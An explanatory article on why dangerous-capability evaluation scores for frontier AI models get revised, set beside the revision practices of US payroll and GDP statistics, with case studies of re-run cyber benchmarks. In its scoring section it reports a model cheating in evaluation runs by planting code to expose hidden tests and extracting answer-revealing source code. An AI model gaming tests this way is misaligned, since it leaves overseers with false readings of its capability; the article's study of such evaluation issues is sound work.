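# Versioning and revision of dangerous-capability evaluation results for frontier AI models

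## What a dangerous-capability result is, and why it can change after publication

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and publish many of the results. A typical result is a single number, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solved or the length of software job it can usually finish.

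These numbers often change after publication. Testers learn how to get better performance from a model they have already tested, or discover that a task was broken, and the model's number changes, sometimes severalfold. Companies and governments base safety decisions on whichever number they have at the time.

### What the tests measure, and who runs them

Evaluators cannot ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they set proxy tasks instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the forms these take at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The simplest is a multiple-choice test on, for example, how to synthesise a pathogen. A human may also mark the model's free-form answers. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and attempts something an attacker would have to do. In human uplift trials,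 researchers measure how far people get with a difficult task when the model helps them.

Developers use the score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. They define capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which their safety policies require more protection. Shah and colleagues describe the usual argument from a low score, which is that a model that fails the proxy tasks probably lacks the capability, so misuse is implausible and extra mitigations are unnecessary. An underestimate is therefore the more serious error, because it can lead to a release without protections that the model needed. Because developers cannot test continuously, they leave a safety buffer and start preparing when a score reaches a level somewhat below the threshold.

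The thresholds are loosely defined. No one can determine directly from a test whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of these evaluations as "not fully mature" and cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models.

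Developers test their own models first. Governments now test them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The most prominent independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI models work autonomously. METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists most of its studies as partnerships with the developer and a few, such as those on the Chinese DeepSeek models, as done without company involvement.

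An evaluator that partners with a developer gets early access to a model, but with conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI for several of its checks that it was not badly underestimating the model.

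The result was a "50% time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded from this result and the trend across earlier models that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to two dangers: automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and runs beyond human control.

### From a task to a published number

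A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that carries its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

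To get such a figure, METR needs tasks with known human completion times. It uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. The suite METR (2026) described in March had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.

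A result also applies to a particular checkpoint, which is one saved state of the model. Developers save many checkpoints during training and may give testers more than one under the same product name. METR's list has an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", where "early" helps identify the checkpoint.

A bare language model only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a command line and runs it step by step as an agent. METR picks a scaffold and adjusts it on a small development set of tasks, separate from the larger test set so that the tuning does not inflate the final score. It then does six independent runs per task, about 1,000 in all (eight attempts were typical in its March description). Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which is the amount of text the model may process or produce before the run stops, counted in word-sized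 pieces called tokens.

Scoring is pass or fail, but it still requires judgement. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to re-score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had in some runs planted code in its submissions to expose a hidden test suite, and in one task had extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate from the same runs to more than 270 hours. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule.

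Finally, METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's success to how long each task takes a human. The curve is S-shaped, falling from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The published horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A different reasonable choice at any of these steps would have produced a different number. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a capability claim made without describing the test set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration.

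### Elicitation, and why a result is usually a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. It covers prompts, tools, the scaffold, extra training (fine-tuning), and the number of attempts and computing power the model is allowed. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, adds techniques such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having copies of a model criticise one another. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says its methods carry over poorly from one model or task to another.

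The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what better methods could get the same model to do. It exists because success is more informative than failure. A model that breaks into a test server by legitimate means has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, refused on ethical grounds, or received instructions that a bug had cut short.

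METR (2024), in guidelines for evaluators, calls failures of this second sort "spurious" and recommends fixing them, or even counting the run as a success, before treating the score as a measure of capability. A failure to reason correctly about a difficult technical concept is "real" and should still count as a failure. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. The two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in practice, and an easy fix for one kind of task sometimes worsens performance on another.

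For this reason, evaluators usually read a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies this reading to token budgets. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score understates the model's ability.

Reading a result as a lower bound on a model's capability assumes that the successes are genuine, and not due to cheating, a faulty scoring script or answers memorised from training data. Statistical error can still make the estimate too high, and an estimate of 11.3 hours with an interval from 5 to 40 may well be. Within these limits, a lower bound is the right default reading, because outsiders who obtain a model will keep looking for better methods after the evaluators have finished.

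How hard evaluators should look for dangerous capabilities is unsettled. Shah and colleagues use the effort a motivated bad actor would make as their standard, but concede that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop. Outdoing every plausible attacker would be more cautious, but they think it would probably waste effort that could do more for safety elsewhere.

### The early evidence, and what has changed since

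*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) gave the first systematic estimate of how much methods applied after training can add to a model's capabilities. It sorted these methods into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. It compared them by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would need to train an unenhanced model to the enhanced model's score. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some factual and mathematical tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was above 20.

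Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above a factor of 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also varied by task. One technique had a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. The paper recommended a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should start at a capability level below the one that looks dangerous today.

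In March 2024, METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. In the same simple scaffold, the raw version of the model solved 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's further-trained version from June 2023 solved 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so a tester can easily lower a score by accident.

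METR tentatively concluded that it was not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer had trained it competently for agent work. The evidence was thin because the tasks were not dangerous, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service, and it had spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerated the first jump.

Later models have weakened that conclusion, especially about the token budget. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just added cost. Models released since about November 2025 benefit from far more tokens.

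*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. It held the scaffold constant and used deliberately simple methods. Scores rose substantially on several tests in mathematics, expert knowledge and computer work, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On software-engineering tasks, AISI puts the improvement from 1 million to 10 million tokens at about 25%. On a medical benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Where larger budgets do raise scores, a budget that was generous for one generation of models can leave much of the next generation's capability unmeasured.

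### Five reasons for a different number

When an evaluator publishes a second figure for a model, the difference can come from any of five sources. The examples here are invented.

1. Better elicitation: testers give last year's model a debugger and more tokens, and it solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks where it had solved 30.
2. Changed tasks: an evaluator drops ten puzzles whose solutions have leaked onto the web, and a model's score falls from 60% to 52%.
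3. Corrected scoring: a script had been rejecting right answers that ended in a blank space, and after the repair 40 passes become 47.
4. A corrected statistical model: an analyst finds a slip in the curve-fitting code, and a horizon of five hours becomes four without a single new run.
5. A different checkpoint: the developer trains a model for another month, testers repeat the April tests in May, and the score under the same product name rises by 12 points.

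Only the first four can revise a result for one fixed model, because the fifth is a new measurement of a different model, however similar the label. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, and McFadyen and colleagues stated that they used the newer one and that AISI's initial evaluation had not. Without that note, a reader comparing the two sets of figures could attribute the model's improvement to better testing.

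Of the four kinds of revision, better elicitation almost always raises a score, because testers keep the stronger result. Corrections to tasks, scoring or statistics can raise or lower it. If a correction lowers the score, the old figure overstated the model's capability and can't be treated as a lower bound.

A result often changes for several reasons at once. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, altered or removed other tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, moved all its testing to different software, and re-estimated 14 models. Five weeks later it corrected a mistake in the statistical fit. A reader with only the first and last figures for one of those models could not have told how much each change contributed to the difference. Official statisticians have long dealt with this problem by keeping every vintage,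 the full set of estimates as it stood on a given date. Evaluators have no settled practice of this kind, so when two figures for one model differ, the first step is to find out what changed.

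## How official statistics record their own revisions

US statistical agencies publish their main economic figures early and revise them on a schedule. Two of the most closely watched are the monthly change in the number of jobs on employers' payrolls and the quarterly growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. The agencies normally publish at least four successive values for each. They release the early values knowing they will change, because governments, firms and central banks have to act before the full data arrive. They keep the old values on record after replacing them.

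### Payrolls: three estimates and a benchmark

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers how many people they had on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. BLS publishes its first estimate about three weeks after that pay period. It has only 10 to 16 days to collect replies before then, and many employers cannot answer in time. BLS publishes a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that, then leaves the figure unchanged until an annual correction called benchmarking.

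Most of the monthly revision comes from employers' late replies. The estimate goes down if the late employers added fewer jobs than the prompt ones, and up if they added more (BLS, 2013). BLS also seasonally adjusts the headline figure to remove regular swings such as Christmas hiring, and recalculates that adjustment when the underlying numbers change. Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted figures can separate the two causes. When BLS revised September and October 2024, the adjusted job gains for the two months rose by 56,000 in total and the unadjusted gains by 28,000, so BLS attributed half of the revision to late replies and half to new seasonal factors.

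The extra replies make the later estimates somewhat more precise. BLS puts the standard error, a measure of how far a sample-based figure is likely to stray by chance, at about 82,000 jobs for the first estimate and 73,000 for the second. Since 2003 the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down, compared with 61,000 between 1979 and 2003.

The survey also has a gap that more replies cannot fix, because new firms are not yet in the sample and closed firms do not answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* describes how BLS fills this gap with a model based on past patterns of openings and closings. Once a year, BLS checks the resulting estimate against the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers file, and adjusts its March employment level to match.

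The correction for March 2025 was unusually large. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), published in September, gave a preliminary figure of −911,000 jobs. The final figure, in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was −862,000, or 0.5% of total employment. Corrections over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2%, with none above 0.3%. The preliminary figure for March 2026 is only −79,000. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) describes such a figure as the difference between two independent counts, each with its own errors, so BLS does not treat even the tax records as error-free.

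### GDP: one quarter, four values

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate of GDP growth about a month after each quarter ends, then second and third estimates at roughly monthly intervals. It also publishes an annual update, which normally covers several past years. Less often, historically about every five years, BEA publishes a comprehensive revision, which may also change definitions and methods for the whole series.

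BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists the headline figure from each release, including those for the first quarter of 2026. These figures exclude inflation and are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Growth | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | 30 April | 2.0% | First release |
| Second estimate | 28 May | 1.6% | Lower investment and consumer spending |
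| Third estimate | 25 June | 2.1% | Lower imports, partly offset by lower consumer spending |
| Annual update | 30 September | 2.5% | More complete source data and improved methods |

*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* gives the cause of the May change, and *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* gives the cause of the June change. BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP because the figures for consumer spending and investment include them even though they were produced in other countries, so lower imports raise GDP. The July and August releases repeated the 2.1% figure.

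The second estimate used more data than the advance estimate but was further from both later figures, so the four values did not converge steadily.

The September change had several possible sources. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, based on new business surveys, 2023 tax returns, recalculated seasonal factors and improved price measures. For legal services, BEA replaced the consumer price index with an index of its own, because BLS had largely stopped publishing the consumer index and the unpublished values it supplied instead had become erratic. Replacing a price index can change measured growth even if the spending data stay the same.

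### Reading a vintage table

A list of successive values is enough to track one quarter, but showing what people knew about the whole economy on a given day requires a collection of vintages, each containing the data available on a particular date. Croushore and Stark (2001) built such a collection for the United States, described in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*. Each column is a vintage, and each row is the month or quarter that the figures describe. The vintages start in November 1965 and record what was available on the 15th of the middle month of each quarter. For example, the column for 15 August 1968 contains the data an economist could see on that date, covering the first quarter of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968.

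The same layout works for payrolls. The table below uses BLS's seasonally adjusted figures for 2025, in thousands of jobs added. Each report came out the month after the one it is named for. The July report, for example, appeared on 1 August. Once a month has its third estimate, later columns repeat that value.

| Reference month | April report | May report | June report | July report | August report |
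|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 177 | 147 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| May | | 139 | 144 | 19 | 19 |
| June | | | 147 | 14 | −13 |
| July | | | | 73 | 79 |
| August | | | | | 22 |

Reading across a row gives the history of one month. BLS first reported 139,000 new jobs for May, then 144,000, then 19,000.

Each column shows the estimates as they stood on one date. In the June report, the latest three months averaged 150,000 new jobs, and hiring looked steady. In the July report, the latest three months averaged 35,000. Of these two reports, only the June one was available to people making decisions in July 2025.

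The diagonal (177, 139, 147, 73, 22) contains the first releases, so it is useful for comparing months at the same stage of completeness. No BLS report printed that series as its current estimate, because each report revised the earlier months. The right-hand column is less suitable for comparing months because it mixes third estimates for April to June with a second estimate for July and a first for August. In 2025, the third estimate was lower than the first for every month for which BLS published both, so the newest entry in a column tended to be revised down later.

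Croushore and Stark found that rebuilding old vintages was far harder than saving them would have been. By 2001 they had spent eight years collecting the data, most of which undergraduate interns typed in. They had to work out which figures were available on which day, and old publications describing revisions did not always include the revised numbers' release dates. The current version of the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* adds new data every month and offers either complete vintages or just the first, second and third releases. BLS has its own archive of payroll vintages since May 2003, described in *CES Vintage Data Information*. It puts releases in rows and reference months in columns, the reverse of the Philadelphia Fed's layout.

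### What changes when the vintage changes

Revisions can be large even for growth rates averaged over several years. US business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the November 1995 vintage of the data, but by 2.7% a year according to the August 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from BEA's switch to chain weighting in 1996, which continually updates the prices used to value output. BEA had previously valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which gives too much weight in later years to goods that have become cheaper, such as computers.

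Croushore and Stark tested whether such revisions affect forecasts. They used a simple model that predicts output growth from the previous four quarters to forecast average growth over the following year, starting in November 1965 and moving forward a quarter at a time. One run used only the data available at the time of each forecast, and the other used the August 1999 figures throughout. The typical error (the root-mean-square error), measured against the August 1999 figures, was 2.38 percentage points with the original data and 2.40 with the revised data.

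Better data therefore did not improve the forecasts on average, probably because the model's errors were much larger than the revisions. For particular periods, such as 1976, the two sets of forecasts differed considerably. The choice of which growth figures to treat as actual mattered more than the choice of input data. When Croushore and Stark scored the same real-time forecasts against values published a year after the forecast period, the error rose from 2.38 to 2.67. Against the last vintage before the next comprehensive revision, it was 2.80. A forecaster's measured accuracy therefore depends on which vintage is used, and there are reasonable arguments for each. One argument for an earlier vintage is that few people would expect a forecaster in 1970 to predict the accounting methods of 1996.

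Data revisions can also change the results of published research. Croushore and Stark (2002) repeated three well-known studies on different vintages of the data in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?* Kydland and Prescott's 1990 description of how output, prices and spending move over the business cycle held up well. For example, the correlation between output and consumption stayed between 0.82 and 0.88.

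Hall's 1978 test of consumer behaviour gave a different result when it was rerun on revised data. Under the theory he tested, people plan their spending over a lifetime, so last quarter's consumption should contain everything useful for predicting this quarter's, and earlier quarters should add nothing. The test did not reject the theory on the May 1977 vintage of the data, but it did on the February 1998 vintage for the same quarters, at the usual 5% level (p = 0.02). The rejection appeared only after the switch to chain weighting.

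The third study, by Blanchard and Quah in 1989, separated shocks to supply from shocks to demand. The estimated responses kept their general shape across vintages, but some responses to demand shocks were up to five times as large with 1998 data as with 1988 data. Croushore and Stark traced part of the difference to the statistical method, which was very sensitive to small changes in its input.

Croushore and Stark distinguished information-based revisions from structural ones. An agency makes an information-based revision when it receives more complete data about what it was already measuring, and a structural revision when it changes how it measures, through a new definition, base year or method of aggregation. Structural revisions can make the figures worse for some purposes. Before chain weighting, each move to a newer base year made the data for distant decades worse, so Croushore and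 Stark thought that someone studying the 1970s might have done better with a vintage from the 1980s than with one from the early 1990s. They recommended testing new results on old vintages as well as old results on new data.

### News and noise

People who use a first release want to know whether they can predict its revision. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) sets out two models of revisions. Let X₁ be the first release, X₂ the revised value, and R = X₂ − X₁ the revision.

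Under the news model, the first release is the best forecast that anyone could make with the data available, and the revision comes from information that arrives later:

X₂ = X₁ + v, where v is uncorrelated with X₁.

Under the noise model, the first release is the revised value plus a measurement error:

X₁ = X₂ + u, where u is uncorrelated with X₂.

Each model has a regression that can reject it. To test news, regress the revision on the first release:

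R = a + bX₁ + error.

If the revision is news, a and b are both zero. To test noise, regress the revision on the revised value:

R = c + dX₂ + error.

If the revision only removes noise, d is zero, and c is also zero if the errors average to zero. In the noise model b is negative, because an unusually high first release is probably high partly because of error and will tend to be revised down.

An invented example with four quarters shows the difference. The figures are growth rates in per cent.

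| Quarter | News: first | News: revised | News: revision | Noise: first | Noise: revised | Noise: revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |

In the news case, a first release of 1 was revised up once and down once, and so was a first release of 3. The regression gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the user can do no better than accept the first release. The noise case swaps the first and revised values. The regression now gives a = 1 and b = −0.5, so the predicted revision is 1 − 0.5X₁. This matches the data for a first release of 4, which falls to 3, and a first release of 0, which rises to 1. For a first release of 2, the predicted revision is zero, which is right on average, although the value falls to 1 in one quarter and rises to 3 in the other.

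The variance of the figures also helps distinguish news from noise. In the news case, revision doubles the variance from 1 to 2, because a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. In the noise case, revision halves the variance by removing the error.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these ideas to US gross national product, the headline measure before GDP, for 1976 to 1982, and their results favoured news. They regressed the revision of real growth, from the estimate published 15 days after the quarter to the final one, on that early estimate. The slope was −0.01 and the intercept 0.40, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Interest rates, share prices and the season did not help predict revisions either. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimate to 4.6 in the final one.

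The finding has limits because the sample was short, which makes a modest pattern hard to detect, and Mankiw and Shapiro had deliberately removed changes of definition. One small revision, between the estimates at 45 and 75 days, was predictable. Unpredictable revisions can also be large. If the 15-day estimate showed no growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Cleveland Fed, put the average revision for 1974 to 1984 at 1.6 percentage points, ignoring sign, when growth averaged 2.9%.

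Early figures for the US money stock, by contrast, fitted the noise model. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that the difference arose from how the BEA and the Federal Reserve worked. BEA staff met to adjust their estimates by judgement before publication, whereas the Federal Reserve, which also controls the money supply, might have been reluctant to use such discretion.

Using data from 1965 to 1995, Croushore and Stark found that first-year revisions were mostly news and that later ones were a mixture of news and noise. Only revisions to output in current prices looked like news throughout. The mixture is unsurprising, because later revisions include changes of definition and method that fit neither model.

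Payroll data also show why a few months of downward revisions are weak evidence of a lasting bias. The third estimates for 2025 were all lower than the first, but those for 2021 were higher by an average of 159,000 jobs. Since 2003, the average difference has been only +8,000 jobs.

### Judging a decision by the data of the day

Athanasios Orphanides brought the same approach to monetary policy in "Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data" (2001). His example was the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate i from inflation π and the output gap y, the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain:

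i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2.

Suppose inflation is 3% and the output gap at the time appears to be −2%. The rule recommends a rate of 4.5%. If later revisions put the gap at zero, the same rule recommends 5.5%. A historian who uses the revised data will then conclude that a central bank that followed the rule exactly had set its rate one percentage point too low.

Orphanides found that policy recommendations based on the data available at the time differed considerably from those based on revised data, and that estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour based on revised data were misleading. Judging whether officials decided well requires the vintage of the data they had, while the revised data are the right ones for judging whether the decision turned out well.

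This argument excuses officials only for lacking information that did not yet exist. The usual size of revisions is known in advance, so a central bank that treated a first estimate as exact could still deserve criticism.

### Revision policies and the dismissal of August 2025

Revision policies are meant to stop agencies from revising whenever they like and discarding the old figures, which would leave users unable to tell a routine correction from a convenient one. BEA keeps its policy in a public handbook and announces revisions in advance. Its preview of the September 2026 update, published in June, gave the date, the quarters affected, the new data and the changes of method. A GDP release gives the date of the next one, and BEA (2026) includes a technical note on the sources of revision. BLS likewise announced in August 2026 that it would publish the final benchmark for March 2026 in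 February 2027 and leave its official estimates unchanged until then. Its vintage archive preserves the old figures and has a sheet of comments on unusually large revisions.

The schedule can still fail. A government shutdown in late 2025 prevented BEA from publishing its third estimate for the third quarter on 19 December. BEA issued an "updated estimate" on 22 January instead and explained the substitution in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026). BLS's table leaves the first estimate for October 2025 payrolls blank, which is more honest than filling in a figure afterwards.

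A good record of revisions does not protect an agency from political attack. The payroll report of 1 August 2025 lowered the job gains for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures had been rigged. The following month, Axios' *Job market cracks are bigger than they originally looked* (2025) reported that administration officials were using the agency's revision procedures to attack its statistics. The labour secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, said that the preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs gave Americans further reason to doubt the integrity of BLS data.

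The August revision was large, but within what the survey's known error allowed. June's figure fell from 147,000 in the first estimate to 14,000 in the second. That drop of 133,000 was about four times the average change at that stage since 2003. *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report*, an analysis by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, gives a standard error of about 83,000 for a monthly change. The 95% interval around the first estimate therefore reached slightly below zero and included the second estimate.

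In BLS's published figures, the revision lowered the unadjusted job gains for May and June by 182,000. By the method BLS used for the 2024 revision, late replies explain about that much of the total change, and new seasonal factors explain the other 76,000.

The tax records are an independent check. If BLS had wrongly removed a quarter of a million jobs in August 2025, the next benchmark should have tended to add them back. Instead, the preliminary benchmark for March 2026, which measures the error accumulated since March 2025, lowered employment by another 79,000. Errors in other months may have offset each other, and the final figure is not yet out, but so far there is no sign in the tax records that the revision removed jobs that existed.

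## Two cyber benchmarks re-run with better tools in 2024

Dangerous-capability results have no revision schedule like those of BLS and BEA, so a first score can stand until somebody chooses to run the test again. In 2024 two outside teams re-ran well-known hacking benchmarks and got far higher scores. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, re-ran tests that Meta had published. Palisade Research, a non-profit, re-ran puzzles on which Google DeepMind had reported a low score. Project Zero also repeated Meta's method on the same models, which makes its increase fairly easy to explain, whereas Palisade never ran the model that DeepMind had tested.

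### Meta's first result

In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests for language models. Part of it was meant to track whether models were learning to exploit flaws in software. Two groups of tests concerned memory safety. Programs in languages such as C can write data outside the space reserved for it, and attackers use such errors to crash or control the program.

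Each test gave the model a short program, usually generated at random so that the model could not have memorised it. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to find an input that overran a block of memory and changed a particular value. It earned 0.5 for changing the value at all and 1.0 for changing it to the required one. The advanced memory-corruption tests covered a wider range of flaws and were pass or fail. Meta queried each model several times and averaged the scores.

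The best score was 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tests and 0.24 on the advanced ones. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that no model did very well and that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states". They also expected models' ability to grow as they got better at coding.

### Project Zero's re-run

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer in a fixed format. It could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which a human researcher would do.

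Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it tools for reading code, doing calculations and watching the program run. The model could make 10 or 20 separate attempts at a task, each with up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether any had worked.

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt themselves as a bridging run, which tests the same model under both the old and new methods to measure the effect of the change. The table gives their results for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Meta had tested.

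| Method | Buffer overflow | Advanced, original tasks | Advanced, repaired tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (crash detector on for the advanced tests) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
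| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Neither team named the dated snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo it used, but the bridging run came close to Meta's figures, so any difference between snapshots probably mattered little. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Meta's average estimates how well a model does on one try, while the Naptime figures in the last row count the best of 20. Allowing retries is still legitimate elicitation, since an attacker who can check the result automatically can also try again.

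On the buffer-overflow tests, elicitation explains essentially all of the rise. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt, and to 1.00 with more attempts. Retrying without the tools raised it to only 0.20. Every success without them earned half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with further retries.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced tests is harder to interpret, partly because it compares different models. Mistral Small scored 0.24, whereas GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 to 0.76. Project Zero had also added a crash detector, which stops a program when it misuses memory and so makes crashes easier to reproduce. The detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 with the same prompt. Of GPT-4 Turbo's total rise of 0.60, 0.16 therefore came from the changed measure and 0.44 from elicitation.

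There is no single way to divide that 0.44 between tools and retries, because Naptime added 0.04 when the model had one attempt and 0.34 when it had 20.

Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the generated programs contained a check that crashed on unexpected characters, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. When they removed the check and re-ran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the repaired tasks the rise was 0.43, of which the crash detector accounted for 0.14. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on those tasks, at 0.58.

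Project Zero published both sets of results together, but the introduction to its post gives only the 0.76. Six months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Palisade's re-run, still cited 76%.

The benefit from Naptime also varied by model. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.21 on the buffer-overflow tests using Naptime and 0.19 using Meta's prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 0.26 with Naptime but up to 0.72 after Project Zero added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

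Despite the high scores, Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Every test contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas a real researcher spends much of the time deciding where in a large system to look.

### InterCode-CTF: four teams, four set-ups

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver searches files or programs for a hidden piece of text called a flag. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such puzzles from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. In the first results, from 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of them.

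In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Ultra 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 puzzles they used. That September, the EnIGMA paper reported that its agent had solved 72 of 100 and credited the agent's interactive tools. In December, Palisade reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%.

Palisade used well-known techniques. GPT-4o wrote down its reasoning before each command, and a second OpenAI model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through. The agent could take 30 turns instead of the original 10 and had five attempts at each puzzle. Palisade also pre-installed software that the agent had tried to use in earlier runs.

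Turtayev and colleagues compared their 95% result with DeepMind's 29% and concluded that earlier studies had not drawn out the models' full abilities. This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the two studies used different models as well as different methods.

Palisade and DeepMind also used different puzzles, but this explains little of the difference in their results. Palisade dropped 15 puzzles, most of which needed web pages no longer available, and kept seven that DeepMind had excluded. Even if Palisade's agent solved all seven, it must have solved at least 74 of the other 78.

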